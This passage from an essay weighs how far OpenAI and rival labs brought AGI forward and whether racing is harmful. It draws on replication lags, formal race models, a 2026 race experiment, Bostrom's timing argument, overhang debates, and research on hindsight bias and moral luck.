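A more serious problem is the assumption that money is what limits progress toward AGI. If AGI depends only on computing power becoming cheap enough, a lab that builds impressive products early does not bring AGI closer, and people only see the intermediate steps sooner. If AGI depends instead on a series of ideas that someone has to think of and test, finding one of them a year early may bring AGI forward by as much as a year. The truth is somewhere in between, and people who disagree about where will also disagree about how far OpenAI moved timelines, even if they agree about its effect on funding.

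The model also measures only hastening. When they had compared their estimates, Christiano suggested that new entrants were probably more important than the shift in dates, and Habryka said that they worried him most as well. With both Microsoft and Google committed to AI, he expected regulation to have a much harder time. (Somebody else replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors.)

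### How long rivals took to catch up

We can look at how long other labs took to match a result instead of tracking funding. By this reasoning, if rivals caught up in six months, the first lab was at most about six months ahead of what would have happened anyway.

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier applied this method to GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months, but the first successful deliberate replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. The independent group EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed. By Cottier's estimates, the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million and Meta $1.7 million, because Meta had better chips and could draw on two more years of published methods and tools.

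The method gives 7 months or 23 depending on whose success we count, which is one of its weaknesses. Publication dates can also mislead. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine months, so the public record alone would have made DeepMind look much slower than it was.

A worse problem is that these rivals, like other imitators, had seen the first success. Cottier found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but didn't know that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size. Publicity about GPT-3 was apparently the most important factor making it easier or more likely for others to build similar models. The 7 months therefore measure how fast DeepMind moved after OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-3's success. Without that demonstration, DeepMind might have taken much longer. It might also have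 moved faster if it had been trying to win a race.

Cottier therefore asked how long it would have taken anybody else to discover a model as capable as GPT-3, or the scaling laws behind it, if OpenAI had not published its papers. He estimated 6 months, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 1 and 18 months. His estimate is no longer than DeepMind actually took with OpenAI's papers to read, because finding the scaling laws would have been enough, and that costs much less than training a giant model. The range is more informative than the single figure, because it shows that even after studying nine such models in detail, Cottier could not tell whether OpenAI had been a month ahead or a year and a half.

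Lags are now shorter than Meta's was. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If one frontier lab had held back a model this year, others might have released something similar within months. But this lag, too, is between labs that watch each other closely.

### When the same shock would have come anyway

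To estimate the effect of releasing ChatGPT, we can ask when something else would have surprised the public just as much. Christiano thought GPT-4 would probably have done so, and it came out on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

In another online discussion in 2023, a critic of OpenAI argued that launching ChatGPT some months early had brought AGI forward by at least as many months, because money and talent arrived sooner and then built on each other. Another participant replied that launching a product early need not bring AGI forward by as much, since research would have continued without ChatGPT and the leading labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. The same participant added that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came.

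These two people had different views of how a boom develops. On the critic's view, a boom takes a fixed time to develop after something sets it off, perhaps because companies cannot hire people or build data centres any faster. Starting it fifteen weeks early then brings everything after it, including AGI, forward by fifteen weeks. On the other view, investors respond to what the best available model can do, so what they saw the previous winter hardly matters once GPT-4 is out, and the shift is close to zero. The person defending this second view thought the truth was somewhere in between. That is a fair guess and is compatible with both Christiano's and Habryka's estimates, although Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks is more than even the critic's fifteen unless the early start also changed the race.

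An early, surprising AI release alerts governments as well as investors. If officials respond mainly to publicity, while research depends on factors that change more slowly, then launching ChatGPT early may have given governments a little more time to act before AGI. That would offset some of the harm critics attribute to the launch, but only if governments used the time.

GPT-4's release date can help to excuse the decision to launch ChatGPT but not the decision to found OpenAI, because OpenAI also made GPT-4. To assess the founding, we would need to know when another company would have produced the shock. One commentator guessed in 2023 that Google and others had been about six months from releases of their own, but Google was by then responding to OpenAI.

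### Forecasts and simultaneous inventions

A change in forecasts after an event can overstate how much the event sped up AI development. If experts expected AGI in 2040 the day before a release and in 2035 the day after, the release may have brought AGI forward by much less than five years, because most of the change may reflect what the experts learned about how close AGI already was. Some people who were already familiar with earlier language models hardly changed their AI timelines when ChatGPT came out, because they learned little from it.

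Forecasts also swing too much to measure the effect of a single release. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how predictions of early AGI spread after OpenAI presented its reasoning models o1 and o3 in late 2024, gave way to scepticism during 2025 and came back suddenly in early 2026. In its account, AI became a bit more useful every month throughout this period. If each swing measured the effect of some release, AGI would have moved closer, then further away, then closer again. It would be better to ask forecasters when they would expect AGI if a certain release had never happened, but their answers would be guesses like Habryka's.

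Simultaneous inventions are another kind of evidence. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived independently at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Such cases are good evidence that a particular inventor was replaceable, since someone else would probably have produced the result at about the same time. They are weaker evidence about inventors in general, because we remember the striking coincidences, and because publishing a discovery, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, usually prevents others from making it independently.

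Cottier did not think that simultaneous invention played a significant part in the development of GPT-3 itself. The ideas behind it were widely known, but someone also had to bet millions of dollars that a much larger model would be much better. The history of science provides more evidence about how often two people have the same idea than about how often two organisations make the same expensive bet.

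### OpenAI as a whole

Estimates of the effect of OpenAI's existence are rarer and even rougher. One forum writer guessed in 2023 that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have appeared 3 to 7 years later. The writer reasoned that few organisations could have made GPT-3 or invested in RLHF, and fewer would have tried, but described the estimate as eyeballing and asked for better numbers. Habryka did not give a number for OpenAI, but guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than the launch of ChatGPT did, which suggests that OpenAI's most visible release may not have had the largest effect.

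Extra investment alone could hardly bring AGI forward by years. With g = 2.5, a three-year shift requires investment to rise permanently to nearly 16 times its previous level, and a seven-year shift requires a rise to about 600 times. A shift of that size is plausible only if OpenAI made a discovery, or showed the value of a bet, that others would have missed for years.

Even then, an early delay may not last. A later thought experiment imagines a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, in which models with as much training as GPT-3.5, the basis of ChatGPT, do not arrive until 2025. By then chips are much cheaper, so companies need only about a year to reach the scale of GPT-4, and by 2028 they have nearly caught up with an aggressive forecast for the real world. This is an overhang, in which unused capacity builds up and later produces a sudden jump. The author admits that the story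 is not evidence, and it assumes that chips would have improved quickly even without demand from AI labs. If they had not, much of the original delay would remain. An estimate of how much earlier OpenAI made ChatGPT possible therefore cannot simply be applied to AGI.

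## Whether faster and more crowded AI development is a harm

Blaming someone for bringing AGI forward makes sense only if an earlier AGI is worse than a later one. Most accusers assume this, but some people who worry about AI deny it, and a few have argued that faster development makes AI safer.

### Why haste and competition might be harmful

Faster AI development leaves researchers and governments less time to prepare, but that loss is harmful only if they would have used the time well. If safety research depends on studying the latest models, an extra year with old ones may not help much.

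Competition adds pressure to cut corners. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that AI companies have weaker reasons to be careful than makers of ordinary products. A car maker that sells faulty brakes can expect to lose customers, reputation and lawsuits, but buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex AI model is. Some of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car hits a pedestrian. Testing takes time, and delay hurts a company most when being first is valuable. Companies that would all prefer to be careful may therefore hurry anyway, unless they trust each other to be careful too. Every new company is another that the others have to trust and that can ruin an agreement by breaking it.

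Askell and colleagues admit that being first may not be worth much, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the latecomers' advantage is large enough, companies have less reason to hurry, and competition is less dangerous.

### A model of corner-cutting

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

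A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all have settled on the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than seeing a rival win. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

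ε × se/µ = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, they take full precautions. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by taking fewer precautions.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. The runner-up can overtake by taking fewer precautions, so the leader has to move fast enough that this wouldn't be worthwhile. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up, and large leads are rare when many teams compete. The table gives the risk of disaster at full enmity when µ = 1.

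| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Better information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in this model, so it is worrying when labs advertise their progress. The early entrants also add most of the risk. A single team has nobody to beat and takes full precautions, so the risk is 0. In the first column, a second team raises it to 50%, while a fifth adds only five percentage points. If real races are similar, whoever turns a monopoly into a race bears more responsibility than whoever joins a race that already has four teams.

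Halving enmity also lowers the risk in the first column, from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two. By this reasoning, founding a lab out of distrust of the leader may be more dangerous than founding one to make money.

However, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

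Haste can also be the better choice if the danger is small enough. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, model a race in which developers who skip precautions move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping precautions makes them 1.5 times as fast and a big prize is within reach, the developers as a group do better by skipping them when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, they choose caution without any regulation. Between those levels, they skip precautions even though they would all be better off taking them. But the disaster in this model harms only the developers who took the risk. If it also harmed everybody else, haste would stop being worthwhile at a much lower chance of disaster.

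### How people behaved in an experimental race

The July 2026 experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had 338 participants play an online game in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. If the opponent chose the safe option, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 units and a safe choice earned 1. If the opponent chose the unsafe option, an unsafe choice earned 2 units and a safe choice earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, which players split if they tied.

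A winning or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything. The risk of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds in the 90% group, two players who always chose the safe option could each expect 59 units, and two who always chose the unsafe option could each expect about 7. But a player who chose the unsafe option just once, against an opponent who never did, could expect about 99.

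Players often chose the unsafe option even in the 90% group. The experimenters had predicted fewer unsafe choices there than in the 60% group, but they found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. If two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing the unsafe option next were almost twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it.

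The finding that players chose the unsafe option when they fell behind is less certain than the one about opponents. After a round in which both players chose the safe option, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing the unsafe one by about a quarter. But this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and it did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. The experimenters found both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so both need to be tested again.

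Since every game had two players, the experiment cannot show whether a third would have made things worse or whether a lone player would have been more careful.

### Lives that an earlier AI might save

Delay can also cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which superintelligence might remove. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence at once then increases life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

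(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but someone accused of haste has to defend launching sooner rather than later. Bostrom's second model covers that choice. In it, people die during the wait, but safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the share is 10%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

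The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay, though. In the model, everyone has a one-in-forty chance of dying each year, or about 200 million deaths a year. Today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%.

The same reasoning applies to a single act, such as the launch of ChatGPT. If the launch brought superintelligence forward by one week, the low end of Christiano's estimate, it might save 1.2 million people, or about one in 7,000 of those alive. If only people now alive count, the launch was worthwhile unless it raised the risk of extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk, so this kind of calculation can't show whether the launch did more harm than good.

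In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, though he wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he would not argue that this is the correct stance. If future generations matter too, extinction is far worse than delay, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Some people alive today also oppose accelerating AI. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65.

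### Early warning and overhangs

Faster progress might also alert the public sooner. In the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant suggested that a sudden wave of AI breakthroughs could make ordinary people take AGI more seriously and support regulation more. But governments may still do nothing, as when the Trump administration rejected a pause. The public can also become alarmed too early. Bostrom fears that if people pause and later decide the pause was pointless, they will be less willing to pause when it matters.

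The most influential argument for speed within the AI safety community is that if developers use up the easy improvements now, leaving a smaller overhang of unused capacity, progress will be slower later, when AI is more dangerous.

Christiano applied this to language models. If companies neglected them, he thought, easy improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", and investors would rush in once they saw the profits. In a 2023 illustration, he supposed that making AI look a year more advanced might bring AGI forward by only half a year, since building chips and training researchers take time. If a year close to AGI is worth twice as much to safety research as a year now, the gain and loss cancel out. Christiano did not think this justified going faster in 2023. He believed faster progress had probably been good until about GPT-3 and bad since then.

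Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, recalls hearing Altman's version of the argument at OpenAI in 2022 or 2023. It was that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of chips, because if AGI arrived while chips were scarce, nobody could suddenly run it on vastly more of them. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but he cannot use the scarcity of chips to justify faster progress in algorithms while trying to end that scarcity.

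Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that there is no clear difference between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Ngo has a broader objection, which he calls the "bottleneck of the gaps". People sped up the input to AI they preferred and assumed that some other input would limit progress later. Different people used this reasoning to defend more investment, better algorithms, and better public understanding of what AI can do. If they all succeed, nothing is left to slow progress down. Chips were the last limit they could point to, and companies are now spending huge sums on those too. Ngo adds that many people in AI safety expect AI to improve itself through better software alone, though he does not. If they are right, speeding up software to avoid a jump in hardware leads directly to a jump in software instead.

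In a reply to Ngo, the head of an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI conceded that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". The arguments may still have been partly right about money. Companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year cannot suddenly spend ten times as much, and forecasts that this spending will level off after 2027 fit what Christiano expected. But the big cloud companies have raised their capital spending about fivefold since 2023, so much of the sudden jump may be happening now instead of later. The argument is strongest when some input cannot be sped up, and its defenders should specify which input they mean.

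### An earlier date and a crowded field

Nearly all of these defences are about how soon AI advances. Faster progress could bring earlier cures, earlier warnings and a smaller overhang, but none of these requires more companies. Timing plays no part in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the risk of disaster depends on how many teams there are, how evenly matched they are and how much they mind losing to each other.

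Bostrom's case for speed is also an argument against crowding. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being prepared to pause briefly before releasing it widely. Researchers could test the real system during the pause, and he expects a month of safety work to achieve more then than at any other time. The leading developer could pause on its own, without any new law or treaty, by giving up some of its lead. If many rivals were close behind, it would have little lead to give up, and Bostrom estimates that today's leads are only a few months.

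An engineer who doubles the pace of the leading lab brings AGI forward, but may also give that lab more time for a pause. A founder whose new lab copies the leader six months later may not bring AGI forward at all, but does reduce the time the leader has for a pause. The engineer can argue that earlier cures would save lives, while the founder needs a different defence, such as that it would be worse for a single company to control AGI. OpenAI's backers feared that Google would be that company.

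## Foreseeability, hindsight bias and moral luck

A founder who made the AI race worse may have had no way of knowing they would. People usually blame someone for a harm only if it was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person with the evidence of the time would have expected it. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) describes an imaginary machine that kills a random stranger if a certain man ever takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If the man has never heard of the machine, he is not to blame for a death his breathing causes. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame for the injury, even if they refused to think about where the rock would land.

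### What someone has to foresee

A person who throws a rock is to blame for harm he could have foreseen, even if he didn't foresee it. Trusilo and Danks apply the same standard to companies that build AI for civilian use. These companies bear some responsibility when armed groups adopt their systems, because anyone in the field can see that this will happen. Companies can reduce that responsibility by making the harm less likely, such as by monitoring how people use their models.

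It is less clear whose foresight should set the standard, because some people know more than a reasonable person would. A geologist who can see that a slope is about to collapse has to warn the hikers below, even if an ordinary passer-by would have noticed nothing. In 2015, most machine learning researchers thought AGI was too remote to worry about. By their standard, a race to AGI was hardly foreseeable. But someone who founded a lab because they thought AGI might be coming can't later use those researchers' doubts as an excuse.

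Ignorance is also a poor excuse for someone who should have found out. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed this "culpable ignorance" in 1983. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor did not know about the danger but would have learned of it by reading the latest medical journals. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor is to blame only for not reading them or also for the injury.

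An accuser also has to decide how precisely someone should have foreseen the harm. In a Scottish case, workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords ruled in 1963 that for liability it was enough that a lamp might foreseeably burn a child. Similarly, nobody who founded a lab in 2015 could have predicted that a chatbot would alarm Google seven years later. Accusers who had to show that the founder foresaw this could never blame anyone, but requiring only foresight that AI might somehow go wrong is too loose, because it would let them blame everyone. It is fair to ask whether the founder could have expected a new lab to make the existing ones hurry.

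A harm can be foreseeable but so unlikely that it is reasonable to ignore it. In 1951 the House of Lords heard the case of a woman hit by a cricket ball in the road outside a cricket ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the judges found that the club had taken reasonable care and so had not been negligent. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, had expressed the idea as a formula: a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a £1,000 fence would prevent a 1% chance of £200,000 in damage, the expected saving is £2,000, so the club should build it.

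Even a small probability of human extinction is too large to ignore, but the relevant quantity is how much the act changes it. Suppose a founder believed that Google alone had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a rival lab would raise the risk to 11%. Very few projects are worth an extra percentage point of that risk. If the founder instead sincerely and reasonably believed that the rival would lower the risk to 9%, the same reasoning favoured starting the lab.

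### How known outcomes distort judgement

People who judge past decisions tend to overestimate how predictable the results were, an error called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the war had ended. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred, so three of these groups received false information.

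| Outcome | Average estimate by students who did not know how the war ended | Average estimate by students who believed this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and three other events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

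A second experiment asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points. The task in the third experiment is close to that of someone asking what the founders of OpenAI could have expected in 2015.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had not heard the outcome rated it at 4.3. Similarly, a remark about competing with Google in a founder's old email may look much more important now than when the founder wrote it.

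People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes another study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. So a person's claim to have known all along that OpenAI would start a race is more credible if they wrote the prediction down beforehand.

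Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a success and two failures, though the summaries of the failures are so similar that they may describe the same data. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference in a sample of 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations across all comparisons combined. The bias is probably real, since it has appeared in many other kinds of study, but its size seems to vary a good deal.

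Learning that something happened can be a good reason to think it was likely. If five labs race after a sixth announces an AGI project, that is evidence that labs tend to respond to such announcements by racing. We make a mistake only if we assume that the sixth lab's founder knew this before the announcement.

A related error is outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know what the odds were. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students about a doctor who operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but it kills 8% of patients. Students thought better of the decision if the man survived, although the odds were the same.

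In a 1995 study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found that hindsight had a large effect on judgements of negligence. Participants considered a city that had to decide whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge, where debris could cause a flood. Under the instructions, the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Among participants who saw only what the city knew beforehand, 24% thought the precaution was necessary. Among those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. A third group received a warning about hindsight bias, and 56% of them still found the city negligent.

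In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, published in 2023, Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń investigated how a bad outcome leads to harsher blame. When an act led to harm, people thought the harm had been more probable than when the same act turned out fine, so they considered the person more negligent and more to blame. This suggests that people often blame the unlucky more because they misjudge the risk, and might not if they knew the right probability. However, Baron and Hershey's result suggests that people sometimes blame the unlucky more even when they know the odds.

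*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review, concludes that warning people to be careful has no discernible effect on hindsight bias, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

### Moral luck

Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one of them, who cannot stop in time. The other gets home safely. Most of us would blame the first driver much more, although the only difference between them was whether a child happened to be there. Thomas Nagel used an example like this in a 1976 exchange with Bernard Williams. He thought this judgment conflicts with the common belief that people are to blame only for what they can control. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

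One reply is that we should blame both drivers equally, because they took the same risk. The child's death may have shown how careless the first driver was, but it did not make that driver more careless. On this view, we should judge the founders of AI labs by the risks they took with the information they had, and ignore what happened next.

Others reply that outcomes matter in themselves. The law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, and a driver who felt no worse about killing a child than about skipping a brake check would seem to be missing something. Williams thought that even a driver who killed someone through no fault of their own should feel a different kind of regret from a bystander's.

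Michael Zimmerman suggested a compromise in which the two drivers are equally to blame, but the unlucky one is to blame for more things, the death as well as the neglect. This fits AI quite well. Two founders who took the same risk may deserve equally severe criticism, while the one whose lab set off a race is also responsible for the race and perhaps has a greater duty to help end it.

Much of what looks like luck in the AI race may not be luck. GoodAI, a Czech company founded in 2014, also set out to build general AI, and hardly anyone blames it for the race. *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), a post on GoodAI's website, warned that "the extreme competition is real". But OpenAI began with far more money and some of the best researchers in the field, so it was much more likely from the start to affect its competitors. Someone who judges founders only by the risk they took can therefore still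 blame OpenAI's founders more.

The dispute between these views matters for AI because we don't yet know whether advanced AI will turn out well. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams thought that only success could justify this choice, so the painter could not know at the time whether it was justified. If he is right, we cannot fully judge the founders of AI labs until we know the outcome, whereas we can judge them now if only the risk matters.

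### What people had predicted by 2017

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* recounts a 2011 interview in which he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of engineered pathogens. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Asked how likely it was to lead quickly to human extinction, he replied "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

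Legg also foresaw a race. He thought too few people were aware of the risks, but feared that greater awareness might backfire. By the time mainstream researchers became worried, he said, "we might be risking some kind of arms race" if large companies or governments started to panic secretly. He was right about the companies and governments, though they have raced far more openly than he expected. His separate forecast that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear by the end of 2019 was less successful. He meant a single system that had learned basic vision, movement and language, and readers who later checked the forecast thought DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was the first to qualify.

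This makes it hard for Legg to claim that a race was unforeseeable. According to TIME, he often told job applicants at DeepMind about the risks of AGI to see how they reacted. But predicting that a race might happen is different from predicting that one's own company would help cause it, and Legg did not make that connection in the 2011 interview.

Armstrong and colleagues published their race model in October 2013, a few months before Google bought DeepMind. Besides warning about extra teams and enmity, they recommended that groups merge or work on joint projects. They also described a ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others until all are taking large risks. This is close to what Amodei in 2026 called a race to the bottom.

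The model is weaker evidence that anyone should have expected a race, because it assumed a race and calculated how dangerous it would be. It contained no investors, publications or governments, and it did not explain why a new team would enter. A founder who read it in 2013 would still have had to judge how hostile and closely matched the real teams were.

OpenAI's announcement in December 2015 drew a more specific warning within days. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) imagined a careful researcher, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. If Dr. Good publishes all the principles of AI but delays building an AI until it is safe, Dr. Amoral can use them to build one immediately. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon AI is built. Alexander compared openness to sending every household the instructions for an unstable atomic bomb that anyone could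 build from car parts.

Alexander's argument depended on a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from animal-level intelligence to far beyond human intelligence very quickly. He agreed that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control. So far, AI has improved much more gradually than he feared. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Christiano's arguments for a slower takeoff have been vindicated. OpenAI also stopped publishing the details of its best models, so the unscrupulous developers Alexander worried about never got the plans.

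Alexander had heard that the competition was already heating up and saw OpenAI as "an act of desperation" by people trying to keep up, although people now sometimes cite him as having foreseen that OpenAI would start a race. His essay gives OpenAI's defenders some evidence that well-informed people believed a race was under way before OpenAI existed. But he also noted that many of OpenAI's backers had read Bostrom and were deeply worried about AI, so they cannot say that nobody had warned them of the danger.

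Others disagreed with him at the time. In March 2016, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) argued for open-source AI and against large secret projects, and pointed to the scale of computing resources that human-level AI would require. If it required enormous computers, Dr. Amoral could not build human-level AI at home. That August, *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported that the AI safety community was divided about openness, and that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

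Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which was in circulation by then and appeared in a journal in 2017, was the most careful of these warnings. It argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers will be more evenly matched, and the leader may not be far enough ahead to pause for safety work. Labs now describe this difficulty when they say that none of them can slow down alone.

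He also predicted a problem with OpenAI's promise to share its work. A lab could publish freely at first and become secretive once AI was dangerous, which might avoid most of the harm. But if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, people can't rely on its openness to ensure that they will share in the benefits. OpenAI later became closed and lost much of the trust that its openness had won.

Bostrom seems to have underestimated how much publication speeds up progress. He expected somewhat greater openness to have at most a modest effect, but Cottier found that the publicity about GPT-3 probably helped rivals a great deal, even without the code.

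In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, for comments or discussion. They were therefore familiar with his concerns by 2017, but this is not evidence of what they knew in 2010.

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an online essay from 2017, is the closest to the modern accusation. Hoffman argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous, and that having OpenAI as a credible competitor made an arms race more likely. His argument did not depend on OpenAI giving away its research, although he thought that would make things worse by helping less careful competitors.

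However, the prediction was conditional. Hoffman described the race correctly in 2017 but thought that the two labs probably weren't working on anything very relevant to superintelligence, so their race probably wouldn't matter. In that case, OpenAI would do harm mainly by drawing money, attention and talent away from research on controlling superintelligence.

Many experts were even less worried. When OpenAI launched, Lawrence (2015) wrote in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* that open algorithms were only a first step and that data should be shared too. An engineer who replied to Hoffman had discussed superintelligence with colleagues at a machine learning startup. They took it seriously as a distant problem, but their models struggled with ordinary language, and none of them could imagine how fixing that would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

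The public record may still make the critics look rarer than they were. Hoffman had talked to many people worried about AI and found nobody who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that people hardly discussed such criticisms in public before ChatGPT. He once voted strongly against a post that raised them, and thinks it was because he feared alienating OpenAI. A founder who heard few objections might have heard more by asking. If founders avoided asking, or made people afraid to answer, their ignorance may be culpable in Smith's sense.

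### Forgotten predictions

Readers can easily be too impressed by these warnings, because we still read the ones that came partly true and have little reason to reread the ones that failed. If twenty people each predict a different disaster, and each disaster independently has a 10% chance of happening, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them happens. Whoever predicted it will then seem to have had unusual foresight, but a decision-maker who read all twenty predictions beforehand couldn't have known which one to believe.

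A prediction can also be partly right and partly wrong. Alexander opens his essay with H. G. Wells, who imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel but thought they would inevitably lead to a peaceful world government. We remember his prediction of the bombs more than his prediction of world government. Similarly, people who praise early critics of OpenAI for predicting the race seldom mention the hard takeoff that several of those critics expected.

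Some warnings were reasonable even though the disaster never happened, because people acted on them and prevented it. OpenAI's founders warned that one company might control AGI. Several companies now compete to build it, which could mean the fear was exaggerated or that founding OpenAI helped prevent a monopoly. To count the warning as a failed prediction, we would have to know what Google would have done without competitors.

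### Judging from the record of the time

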